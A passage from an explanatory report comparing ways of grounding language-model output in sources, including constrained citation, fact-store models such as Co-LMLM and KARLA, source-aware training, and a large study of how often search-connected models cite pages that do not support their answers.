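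The low scores for plain copying probably overstate how badly models copy, because a model also failed if it chose the wrong clause or got the format wrong. Those errors are likely the main problem with contracts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks raised the average to 91.3% without CopyGen and to 95.2% with it. Larger models also did better at reproducing random keys, the purest test of copying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 248 of the 250 keys (99.2%) but only 56.0% of the contract clauses.

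Zhang and colleagues did not test web addresses, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Addresses are much shorter than login keys. If a key took 1,000 tokens and errors were equally likely at each one, a model that got 54.5% of keys right would get about 97% of 50-token addresses right. At DeepSeek's rate, the figure would be above 99.9%. An address also has a clear end, which should make overruns less common.

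Other features of addresses make them harder to copy than this estimate implies. Unlike random keys, many contain readable words that a model can replace with equally plausible ones, and a page of search results often lists several similar addresses from one site. A strong current model probably miscopies addresses rarely, while a small one might get a few percent wrong. For both, a source pointer is safer than an address because the model has to produce only a few characters and the software can check them against a list.

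### What the constraint costs in FullCite

The most detailed recent test of these methods comes from Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. Their system, FullCite, requires a document ID and an exact passage after every claim. They compared three ways of getting a model to comply:

- **Prompting.** The model receives instructions and nothing enforces them.
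- **Masking.** Software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an ID or a passage, and restricts the next token accordingly. If the output still breaks the rules, the model starts again, up to three times, with more randomness each time. After the last failure the system prints a fixed refusal.
- **Repair.** The model writes freely. Software then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage from the cited document.

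Repair requires a similarity of at least 0.7, calculated by dividing the number of distinct words that two passages share by the number that occur in either. In one example, the model wrote "responsive" where the source had "responsible". The model got 13 of the source sentence's 14 distinct words right, and its wrong word brings the total across both passages to 15. The similarity is therefore 13/15, or 0.87, which is high enough for repair. Masking would have rejected the whole output and started over.

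The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on questions from ASQA (ambiguous factual questions answered from Wikipedia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA. The table gives the results with masking. The document and passage scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's citations that were right with the share of the right citations it found. The last two columns compare each claim with its cited passage in meaning, with and without the mask.

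| Model and questions | Right document | Right passage | Claim and passage similarity, prompting | Claim and passage similarity, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ASQA | 74.6 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.4 | 17.4 | 64.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen, ExpertQA | 65.8 | 27.2 | 64.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma, ASQA | 39.4 | 30.0 | 63.6 | 72.2 |
| Gemma, BioASQ | 38.9 | 20.8 | 69.4 | 76.1 |
| Gemma, ExpertQA | 56.1 | 27.3 | 69.2 | 68.0 |

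Both models found the right document more often than the right passage, by a wide margin in most rows. Annotators seem to have already marked the input documents as relevant, so picking a suitable one was easier than it would be in a live search. The models still strongly favored the documents listed first. BioASQ questions came with five documents, and the first two received 81.8% of the citations under prompting and 83.9% with masking. The arithmetic above would predict this, since a mask removes forbidden options without changing the model's preferences among the permitted ones.

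Enforcing the structure lowered the similarity between claims and evidence for Qwen on all three sets, by 5 to 11 points. For Gemma, similarity rose on two sets and fell slightly on the third. Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that enforcing the structure reduces the match between claims and citations, but this is true only of Qwen, not Gemma.

Similarity is also a weak measure of support. A passage stating that the library did not open in 1911 would score as very similar to the claim that it did. Under prompting, a model can also invent a quotation that repeats its own claim, which inflates the score. Some of Qwen's decline may reflect the loss of those invented quotations.

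The increase in refusals is easier to interpret. Under prompting, the system refused at most 0.2% of questions in any set. With masking, it refused 5.0% in BioASQ, 17.6% in ExpertQA and 56.6% in ASQA. It refused these questions because it repeatedly failed to produce a valid citation, not because it judged that the evidence was missing. The researchers had already removed questions whose documents contained no explicit support, so many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. However, the researchers suspect that some of the remaining documents were still too vague to quote.

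Yes/no answers also became less accurate when masking replaced prompting, with scores for correct answers falling from 81.8 to 63.9 in BioASQ and from 60.7 to 38.5 in ExpertQA. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the higher scores under prompting because the prompted models often gave no citation for these answers. That matters to someone who needs evidence, but a missing citation doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so the loss seems real. Short factual answers in BioASQ, however, improved from 42.2 to 52.3.

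Repair found the right passage more often than masking for both models on all three sets. With Qwen on ASQA, for example, repair scored 61.9, against 55.1 for masking and 12.8 for prompting. It still refused 41.7% of ASQA questions, though masking refused more. Both repair and masking give the reader an exact quotation, because the software takes the final wording from the document. Together with the GopherCite comparison, this suggests that letting a model write and then attaching the exact text is usually better than forcing every token, at least for small or untrained models. Neither study tested a current frontier model this way.

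### Choosing the evidence before writing

All the systems so far let the model make a claim and then find something to cite for it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order. Their method has three steps:

1. The model selects short passages from the documents that bear on the task.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each sentence of the planned answer.
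3. It writes the answer one sentence at a time, working from the passages in that sentence's group and the sentences already written.

Each group of passages becomes the citation for its sentence, so the model never has to search for support afterwards. In the version that used prompts, software searched the documents for each selected passage and dropped any it couldn't find. In a version with smaller, specially trained models, a mask forced the models to copy passages exactly.

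Slobodkin and colleagues compared this with ALCE, a method in which the model writes its answer and numbered source pointers together. Both methods used Google's Gemini. A separate model judged what share of sentences were supported by the text they cited, which is roughly what this report calls citation coverage. The table includes a variant that merges the second and third steps. The last column shows how closely the wording overlaps with a human reference text.

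| Task | Method | Sentences supported | Cited text per sentence | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | ALCE | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens | 35.2 |
| Long answers | Attribute First | 78.7% | 65 tokens | 35.8 |
| Long answers | Attribute First, merged steps | 89.3% | 48 tokens | 38.6 |
| Summaries | ALCE | 88.7% | 844 tokens | 20.3 |
| Summaries | Attribute First | 79.5% | 93 tokens | 16.7 |
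| Summaries | Attribute First, merged steps | 72.8% | 75 tokens | 19.5 |

For long answers, choosing the evidence first greatly improved support without making the text worse by this measure. Part of the gap arises because ALCE attached no citation to 26.9% of its sentences. If the judge counted those as unsupported, about 68% of ALCE's cited sentences were supported, which is closer to Attribute First's 78.7% but still below it.

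Support fell for summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Attribute First, because ALCE cites whole documents, and a document of 844 tokens is more likely to contain the necessary facts than a selection of 93. Whole documents also take readers more effort to check, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that the shorter citations reduced that effort by more than half. But a summary also has to combine material from several documents, and any fact the model fails to select in the first step is left out of the plan.

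Selecting evidence first makes the model more likely to use what it cites, but doesn't ensure it. While writing each sentence, the model still has its parametric memory and sees text around the selected passages. Even a passage copied exactly may not support the sentence that cites it. The mask guaranteed that every passage the specially trained models selected appeared word for word in the documents, yet those passages supported only 64.4% of the sentences in summaries and 52.7% in long answers.

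## Models that take their facts from a store

Pointers and masks leave the model's parametric memory in place, so it can still draft a claim from what it learned in training. Developers of fact-indexed models try to change the memory itself. One approach trains a model to look facts up in a store, which reduces the need to memorise them. Another lets the model memorise facts but trains it to name the document each one came from. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly on small models, and most of their studies measure the accuracy of the facts rather than of the citations.

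### Leaving facts out of the training loss

At Cornell University, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues developed the first approach, which they described in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). They later renamed their models limited memory language models, or LMLMs.

The training text was about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. Before training, a separate annotating model picked out specific facts such as dates, places and names. It wrote each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, for example "Napoleon", "birth date" and "August 15, 1769". Each fact went into the store, and a lookup went into the text just before the words that state it. The store held 54.6 million facts.

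The training text for one sentence therefore contains "Napoleon was born on", then the query "Napoleon, birth date", then the value "August 15, 1769", and then the date again as part of the sentence.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Zhao and colleagues left the looked-up values out of it:

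L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎; θ), summed over every position t that is not in M

Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and x₍<ₜ₎ for all the tokens before it. M is the set of positions that hold a looked-up value or the marker that closes the lookup. The loss adds up how improbable the model made each token outside M.

Suppose the model at first gives the year 1769 a probability of 0.02. In ordinary training this adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss, and training changes the weights to make the year more probable next time. After enough repetitions the model has memorised it. In an LMLM, the year inside the lookup adds nothing to the loss. The year in the sentence does add to it, but the model can copy that year from the lookup value just before it. If copying gives the year a probability of 0.99, it adds only 0.01. Training therefore rewards writing the right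 query and copying the result much more than memorising the date.

Some facts still end up in the weights. If the annotating model misses a fact, it stays in the loss like any other text.

### A lookup in the middle of a sentence

Once trained, an LMLM would write the sentence about Napoleon like this:

1. The model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then a marker that opens a lookup.
2. It writes the query, "Napoleon, birth date".
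3. Software compares the query with the entries in the store. It looks for the closest meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
4. If the best match is similar enough (at least 0.6 on a scale where 1 is identical), the software inserts its value, "August 15, 1769", and closes the lookup. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown".
5. The model continues the sentence and writes the date.
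6. Software removes the lookup, leaving "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769".

The model writes the date that the reader sees in step 5, and nothing forces that date to match the value from step 4. Zhao and colleagues print two sample biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, from different models, in which the two don't match. Both models looked up his move to the club Kawasaki Frontale, and the store returned the club's name where the sentence needed a date. One model wrote that he joined on July 30, 2015, and the other wrote 2013. At least one date is wrong, and neither came from the lookup, although a log would record a successful lookup right before each.

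The word "unknown" is also a weak safeguard. Zhao and colleagues did not train their models to handle it, so a model may supply a value from its weights anyway.

### How Co-LMLM queries the store

A record made up of an entity, a relation and a value can hold a birth date but not much of what an encyclopedia says. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) replaced these records with short passages of free text. Its annotation instructions include a sentence introducing the Polish painter Stefan Gierowski and mark five facts in it: his dates of birth and death, his nationality, his profession and his artistic movement. This leaves little for the model to learn except how such sentences are worded.

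Co-LMLM also queries its store with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of words. When the model reaches a fact, it produces an opening marker, and software reads the vector the model has computed at that point, which represents the text so far and what should come next. The software then inserts the stored passage with the most similar vector, and the model continues from there.

For this to work, the vector after "Napoleon was born on" has to resemble the vectors of other places where a text is about to give Napoleon's date of birth. Feldman and colleagues therefore paired every marked fact with a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and added a second loss that compares the two:

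ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ) ]

Here fᵢ is the vector at the i-th fact and qᵢ is the vector of its question. The sum runs over all questions in the same batch of training text, and the constant τ, set at 0.07, controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from near misses. The loss is small when a fact's vector is much closer to its own question's vector than to those of the other questions. Feldman and colleagues average this loss with the same loss computed from question to fact, multiply the average by 0.25, and add it to the text loss, which again skips the looked-up values.

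To build the store, they ran the finished model over the annotated text and saved the vector and exact words for every marked fact. Wikipedia alone gave about 240 million entries, and adding a large collection of educational web pages raised the total to 2.2 billion.

Vector queries worked much better than written ones. Co-LMLM, which uses vectors, got 21.7% right on SimpleQA Verified, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. A version that wrote out a question before each lookup got 7.5% right and took about 13 times as long to form each query. However, an auditor can read the passage that a vector query retrieves but not the query itself, so it is harder to tell whether the model searched for the right thing.

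### Results for biographies and short questions

FactScore, a measure from 2023, is the percentage of statements in a generated biography that a trusted reference text supports. One language model writes a biography of a named person. A second model splits it into single statements, such as "he was born in 1925", and checks each one against the reference.

A statement can fail because it is false or because the reference doesn't mention it, so the unsupported part of the biography isn't necessarily wrong. FactScore also measures only precision, so a model that writes three safe statements can score higher than one that writes 30 and gets 25 right. Results depend on which people the biographies describe and which judging model the researchers choose, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

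Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with an ordinary model of the same design and size (360 million parameters) trained on the same Wikipedia text. They also tested Co-LMLM with its store switched off.

| Test | Ordinary twin | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FactScore) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Difficult factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
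| Questions about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Completing a factual sentence (T-REx) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

The store clearly helps, and small models can gain a lot from it. An off-the-shelf model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on far more text than Co-LMLM, scored only 17.5 for biographies. But about two-thirds of the statements in Co-LMLM's biographies are still unsupported. Training on more web text did not improve its biography score (33.3) and raised its SimpleQA Verified score only to 21.7.

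With the store off, Co-LMLM still scores 18.7 on biographies, against 10.0 for its twin without the store, so only about 15 points of the 24-point gain depend on having the store available when the model writes. This is odd, because Co-LMLM should do no better than the twin if training had only moved its facts out of its weights. Perhaps the training makes the model write vaguer statements that are easier to support, but Feldman and colleagues don't report how many statements each version made. The weights also still hold some facts, since Co-LMLM completes 27.4% of the T-REx sentences correctly without any lookup.

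Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's score on SimpleQA Verified is in line with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's on a public leaderboard. Co-LMLM has an advantage here because it looks the answers up, while the test was designed to measure what models can recall from their weights. The comparison shows that a store can replace a great deal of memorisation, but not that Co-LMLM, with 360 million parameters, matches either of the other models at anything else.

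The original LMLMs showed a similar pattern in a separate test of 100 biographies. The version with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 with its store and 12.8 without it, while its ordinary counterpart scored 14.0. Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored 34.0.

### Where lookups go wrong

Feldman and colleagues examined Co-LMLM's answers to 100 randomly chosen PopQA questions to find out why the model fails. They used the version trained on more web text, which got 55 right.

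| What went wrong | Number of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lookup: the store returned something other than the answer | 32 | For the director of the film *The Photo*, the store returned a cinematographer who had nothing to do with it |
| Missing lookup: the model never queried the fact in question | 12 | For the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the year, the genre and the director |
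| Misuse: the store returned the answer and the model failed to state it | 1 | None given |

The model doesn't cause all the wrong lookups. One question asks who wrote *Rage*, a title that at least five books share. The store returned Bob Woodward, who did write a book called *Rage*, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Feldman and colleagues also couldn't always confirm that the store contained the right answer.

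One remedy for missing lookups is to force one before every answer. This fixed six of the 12 cases in the sample. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right ones wrong, because the model would have done better on those without a lookup or with one later in the sentence.

Nobody has done the same analysis for biographies, where the shares are probably different. A PopQA question specifies which fact to look up, whereas a model writing a biography has to select each fact itself, so it has many more chances to begin a statement without a lookup or with a query the store can't answer. The Itakura samples also suggest that, at least in the older design, models misuse looked-up values in longer text more often than one error in 45 implies.

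The answer about the film *The Photo* shows how wrong lookups can build on each other. After naming the cinematographer, Co-LMLM described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine published monthly in Québec. It had looked up "American photographic magazine", "Québec" and "monthly" one after another, and each phrase was real text from the store.

### What a stored value guarantees

Every passage in Co-LMLM's store appears word for word in some document, because the annotating software marks positions in the text without rewriting it. The store can also record which document each passage came from. If a developer showed that document beside each looked-up value, the source would always be real, as with a source pointer that software has checked.

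The 2025 design gives a weaker guarantee. Its annotating model writes out the entity, relation and value, so an entry could contain a fact that the passage never stated. Feldman and colleagues chose to mark positions partly because a model that writes its annotations can drift from the source, especially in long documents. In a check of 790 of their own annotations, though, only 89.1% marked a real fact that hadn't already been marked in the same document.

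The guarantee covers only the looked-up passage, not the words the model writes around it. When no entry is similar enough to the query, Co-LMLM falls back on writing from its weights, so it isn't strictly grounded. Readers wouldn't notice the switch unless the interface showed the lookups, which the researchers remove before scoring.

None of these experiments asked a model for references, so they did not directly measure how often LMLMs would invent them. If an LMLM looked up a reference's author, title, journal and year separately, each could be real and the combination could still match no published work, much as Co-LMLM assembled a magazine from three unrelated passages. A store that kept each reference as a single entry would avoid this, as long as the software printed the entry unchanged. Even then, the model could invent a book in its own prose, as it can with source pointers. Judging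 from the design, a fact store probably makes invented sources less common, but only the software that attaches the source document can rule them out, and only for the citations it attaches.

### How a store compares with RAG

Zhao and colleagues compared a 355-million-parameter LMLM with a version of RAG that placed four Wikipedia passages in the model's input. The LMLM did slightly better on biographies, with a FactScore of 23.9 against 20.1, but RAG was far better at completing factual sentences, getting 75.8% right against 58.7%.

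The biography result is weaker evidence than it looks. The row labelled as the ordinary model has identical scores to OpenAI's released GPT-2, and Zhao and colleagues confirm in an appendix that they ran RAG on that model. They had trained an ordinary counterpart to their LMLM on the same Wikipedia text but didn't use it in this comparison. Part of the 3.8-point lead could therefore come from the training text rather than the store.

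Feldman and colleagues fixed this in 2026 by adding RAG to Co-LMLM's twin, with both models trained on the larger set of web text. Co-LMLM scored higher on SimpleQA Verified (21.7 to 15.3) and PopQA (50.6 to 33.9), but RAG scored higher on TriviaQA (42.5 to 36.9) and T-REx (86.4 to 54.5). The researchers did not test RAG on biographies.

Giving Co-LMLM both its store and the retrieved passages raised its SimpleQA Verified score to 27.8, so the two methods seem to find different facts. The RAG system used a simple keyword search, and models this small are poor at picking the relevant sentence out of several passages. A larger model with a good search engine would probably gain much more from RAG than these did.

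### ReFactX

An LMLM has to be trained from scratch, which would be very expensive for a large model. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) gives existing models a fact store without training them. It indexes more than 800 million facts from Wikidata, a public database, by which tokens can follow any partial fact. The model is prompted to write the command "Fact:" when it needs a fact. Software then blocks every token that would not lead to a fact in the index, until the fact is complete.

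Asked when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model requests a fact and writes that the director is Danny Boyle. It then requests another fact and begins "Danny Boyle". Without the mask, it would continue with "born" and end up with the wrong date. No fact in the index continues that way, so the mask steers it to "date of birth". The index has only one date of birth for Boyle, so the model has to write October 20, 1956.

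The constraint is strongest in cases like this, where only one value is possible. When a relation has many values, such as the films a person has directed, the model still chooses among them using its weights.

After the last fact, the model writes its answer without the mask. Pozzi and colleagues instruct it to use only the facts it found and to say "I don't know" if those facts aren't enough. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which also judged the answers. Precision is the share of given answers that were correct, and accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

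| Questions | Precision, no index | Precision, ReFactX | Accuracy, no index | Accuracy, ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining several facts) | 61.4% | 93.6% | 56.5% | 81.0% |
| Mintaka (varied general questions) | 83.7% | 91.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| WebQSP (simple web questions) | 82.1% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| Private data from a central bank | 23.1% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 42.8% |

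Precision rose on all four sets. On Mintaka and WebQSP, which the model could mostly answer from memory, accuracy fell by 26 and 17 points because the model answered fewer questions. Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share it answered, which on Mintaka was about 61% with the index and 98% without it. Each public set was a sample of only 200 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

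The bank's data is the clearest evidence that true facts don't guarantee correct answers. The model could retrieve only true statements about the companies it was asked about, yet half of the answers it gave were wrong. It did worst on counting questions, getting less than 10% right, because they required it to collect every relevant fact and recognise when it had them all.

Zhao and colleagues tried restricting their LMLMs to queries that matched an entry in the store. This lowered the biography score of their 382-million-parameter model from 31.9 to 23.5. They suspect that their store was too small for this rule, and that a query with the closest meaning is more useful than one forced to match.

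ReFactX guarantees less about sources than Co-LMLM could. Its facts consist of a subject, a relation and a value, with no document attached. A developer could link each fact to its Wikidata page, but a reader would have to look further to find out where Wikidata got it.

### KARLA

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) gave some extra training to existing models, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Their database was YAGO, which holds 109 million general facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from the database with lookups already in place. As in an LMLM, the looked-up values did not count towards the loss.

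Each of the 99 relations in KARLA, such as population or place of birth, has its own token, so the model can pick the wrong relation but can't invent one. When it had to write relations as ordinary text, up to 11% of them did not exist in the database.

KARLA is also trained on failed lookups. In one of every ten practice lookups, the researchers replaced the value with a failure marker, which taught the model to continue from parametric memory. A strictly grounded system would have to stop there. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover text written from memory, but the marker lets software show readers which statements came from the database.

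The four-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80.9% of PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, up from 23.4% before the extra training. Its FactScore for biographies rose from 24.2 to 58.9, so about 41% of the statements still had no support.

Part of that gain depends on a short description of the person that software adds to the prompt. The biography score fell to 39.1 without the description, and it was 33.8 with the description but an empty database. The model seems to need both the description and the database, since the description helps determine what it looks up.

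Crespin and colleagues also tried a form of RAG that put all the database's facts about the subject in the model's input. On PopQA, KARLA beat RAG by more than 20 points at every model size. For biographies, RAG was ahead at three of the four sizes, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points, so the figures don't support their statement that KARLA did better on both tests. The comparison with LMLMs in the same table is also unreliable. The table lists a FactScore of 23.9 for the LMLM with 382 million parameters, which scored 31.9, and gives the 31.9 to a larger LMLM that Zhao and colleagues never trained.

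KARLA's best result comes from a test with altered facts. Crespin and colleagues gave each of 400 subjects in the database the facts of another subject of the same kind, so that Paris might receive the population and area of London, and then asked 1,072 questions. KARLA gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the same base model with the altered facts in its input. The gap was wider for the most famous subjects, at 95.6% to 77.8%, presumably because the weights hold the real facts about them most firmly.

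When KARLA looks something up, its answer depends on the database. Correcting a fact in the database therefore changes the answer at once. But errors in the database also become more dangerous, because the model will repeat them even when its weights hold the right answer.

### Training a model to name its sources from memory

The other kind of fact-indexed model learns facts in the usual way, without a store. It also learns an identifier for the document that contains each fact, and cites that identifier when it answers.

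Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it. The model was trained on all the documents, but its training in citation covered only half of them. When it correctly answered a question about the other half, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time.

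That result depended on repeating the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80% longer. Placing the identifier only once, at the end of each document, worked badly unless the model also recited the rest of the document before citing it. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had tied the identifier to the whole document rather than to the separate facts in it.

The method largely fails on real documents, which are longer and less uniform. In *CITE PRETRAIN*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding the title at the end of the text barely helped, so they generated extra training material that linked facts and titles in both directions.

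- **From source to fact.** A question names the document and asks about something in it, such as "According to *A History of Harrow Sound*, when did the public library open?" The model learns to answer 1911.
- **From fact to source.** A task draws on related passages from several documents, and the answer gives the title after each statement. The model learns to follow "The library opened in 1911" with *A History of Harrow Sound*.

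The extra material came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the length of the original documents. The table shows citation precision for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For the first two sets, a separate model judged whether the cited document supported the claim. For the other two, a citation counted as correct only if it named the document the question came from, so some citations that support the answer may have been marked wrong.

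| Questions about | No added titles | Title at the end | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (ASQA) | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages (ELI5) | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers (SciQAG) | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| New fictional documents (RepliQA) | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Training from fact to source produced most of the improvement, and training from source to fact added a little on three of the four sets. Citation coverage for the two sets with long answers was almost the same as precision. The results are much better than those from adding titles alone, but about seven in ten citations are still wrong.

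Huang and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored zero for web pages and scientific papers. The web-page score means very little, because many of the pages had no usable title and were given one by another language model, which GPT-4.1 had no access to.

A second experiment shows that citing a fact is much harder than recognising a document. With the fictional documents alone, the model named the right title for 95.2% of documents when it saw the full text, but 54.2% of the time when it saw only a question and its own answer. For a model trained with titles at the end, the figures were 27.0% and 7.8%. More passes over the same text helped that model memorise documents, raising the first figure to 74.6%, but did not help it cite them, as the second figure fell to 6.0%.

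Training alone doesn't stop such a model from writing a title that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues prevented this with a mask that permits only titles on the list of training documents, and Khalifa and colleagues restricted their identifiers in the same way. A small model without this restriction wrote most of the training tasks that go from fact to source. It had access to the passages, but about 5% of its examples contained an invalid title and had to be thrown out. An unrestricted model citing from memory would presumably do worse.

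With the mask, wrong citations become unsupported ones, as they do with masked pointers. Readers also need the developer's list to follow the citations. If a language model made up a title for an untitled web page, that title is a valid identifier inside the system, but a reader who searches for it online may find nothing and be unable to tell it from an invented source.

A model can cite the correct title without having learned the fact from that document. Before the added training, Qwen2.5 already cited Wikipedia with 20.0% precision, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it often named the subject of the question, which tends to be the title of the article. The fictional documents offer a better test, since the model can't have seen them before. Huang and colleagues sorted these by how easily someone could guess the title from the question and answer. Precision was 55.9% for the easiest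 group and still 40.0% for the hardest, so the model had learned real links between facts and documents as well as how to guess titles.

Citing from memory has the practical advantage of needing no search. Huang and colleagues calculate that RAG requires about 130 times as many input tokens per question. In their tests, though, citing from memory gave better citations only when the search was poor. Citing the retrieved documents otherwise worked better, and a system that combined the two generally did best.

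## Real sources that do not support the answer or were not used

Most links from current search-connected models lead to real pages, but those pages often don't contain what the answer says. In a study of 761,495 citations, about three in ten had this problem. Models also cite pages that they didn't use to produce the answer. This matters less to a reader who opens the page and finds the claim there.

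### How CITETRACE scored citations

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, built the CITETRACE dataset from questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer communities. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities, on subjects from medicine and law to cooking and bicycles. They chose communities where good answers need expertise and companies have a commercial interest in the answers.

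In March and April 2026, the researchers put the 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers could download the cited page for 63.2% of the citations, and removing defective extracts left 761,495 to score.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did the scoring. To score fidelity, it compared the text carrying the citation with the text of the cited page and chose one of five labels.

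| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page supports every claim in the text | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page supports the claims, but the text leaves out an important qualification | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The text reverses what the page says or turns a cautious statement into a firm one | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has only loosely related evidence | 6.1% |
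| Fabricated | The page supports none of the claims | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues count the last two labels as failures, which gives their headline figure of 30.6%. In most of these cases, the cited page just doesn't contain the claim, which may still be true, although the researchers describe the citations as distorting their sources. For example, one answer correctly described the layers of YOLO, an image-recognition system, but cited a tutorial that doesn't mention them. The 30.6% excludes "amplified" and "contradicted", the two labels closest to distortion in the ordinary sense. With those included, 38.8% of citations lacked full support.

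To rate suitability, GPT-4o mini sorted each page into one of ten subjects and one of six types of publisher, and a fixed table gave each combination a score from 1 to 5. A blog about medicine scores 1, while a forum about programming scores 5 because programmers treat sites such as Stack Overflow as authorities. Pages scoring 1 or 2 counted as unsuitable, and 27.1% of citations were to such pages. The share was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance and 21.1% for the rest.

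Panels of ten specialists per subject rated the same combinations, and every score in the table was less than two points from their consensus. But the table scores pages by kind, so a careful doctor's blog fails and a poor research paper passes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog on exercising after giving blood, and the citation got full marks for fidelity but the lowest score for suitability.

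### Problems with the fidelity scores

GPT-4o mini agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 200 citations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.858 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But this check can't reveal errors in the text that the software extracted for scoring, and the extraction method differed between providers.

For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the software extracted two sentences around each citation marker. Seo and colleagues call this conservative because the extract is unlikely to miss the cited claim. This method seems more likely to inflate the failure rate, since the extra sentence may come from another source and make a valid citation appear unsupported.

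For Anthropic's models, the software used a field called "cited_text". In Anthropic's citation feature for supplied documents, the quoted text comes from the source, not the model's answer. If this field works the same way, GPT-4o mini was comparing each source with itself. The blood donation example suggests it does, because the text attributed to Claude repeats the blog's sentence almost word for word. Excluding Anthropic's two models leaves eight, with a failure rate of 35.6%.

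At least one of the failures the researchers print looks mislabelled. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which means about 99.4% survived. GPT-4o mini labelled the citation "fabricated", and the researchers defended the label by searching the page for "99.4%" and a few phrases from the answer. Nobody has counted how many other failures are correct calculations or summaries.

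The true rate could therefore be above or below 30.6%, and the differences between providers are less reliable than the overall figure. In the table of results for each model, "Unsupported" is the fidelity failure rate, and the last two columns concern answers with at least one unsupported citation.

| Model | Unsupported | Unsuitable | Citations per answer | Answers affected, if errors were independent | Answers affected, observed |
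|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 5.3 | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 12.7 | 83% | 63% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 6.8 | 74% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 7.2 | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.7 | 99% | 88% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 11.4 | 99% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 8.8 | 99% | 90% |
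| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 5.8 | 96% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 9.0 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 6.4 | 98% | 86% |

Models with fewer unsupported citations tended to cite less suitable sources. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Claude Haiku took 12.8% and 31.8%. The pattern remains without the Anthropic models, so the "cited_text" problem can't fully explain it.

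In Seo and colleagues' analysis, the provider accounts for 88% of the variation between models in fidelity and 96% in suitability. They suggest that this is because models from one company share a search system. That makes sense for suitability, but for fidelity the provider also determined how the software extracted the text. The model itself can also make a large difference. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro share a search system and an extraction method, yet the reasoning model had about half Sonar's rate of unsupported citations.

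### From one citation to a whole answer

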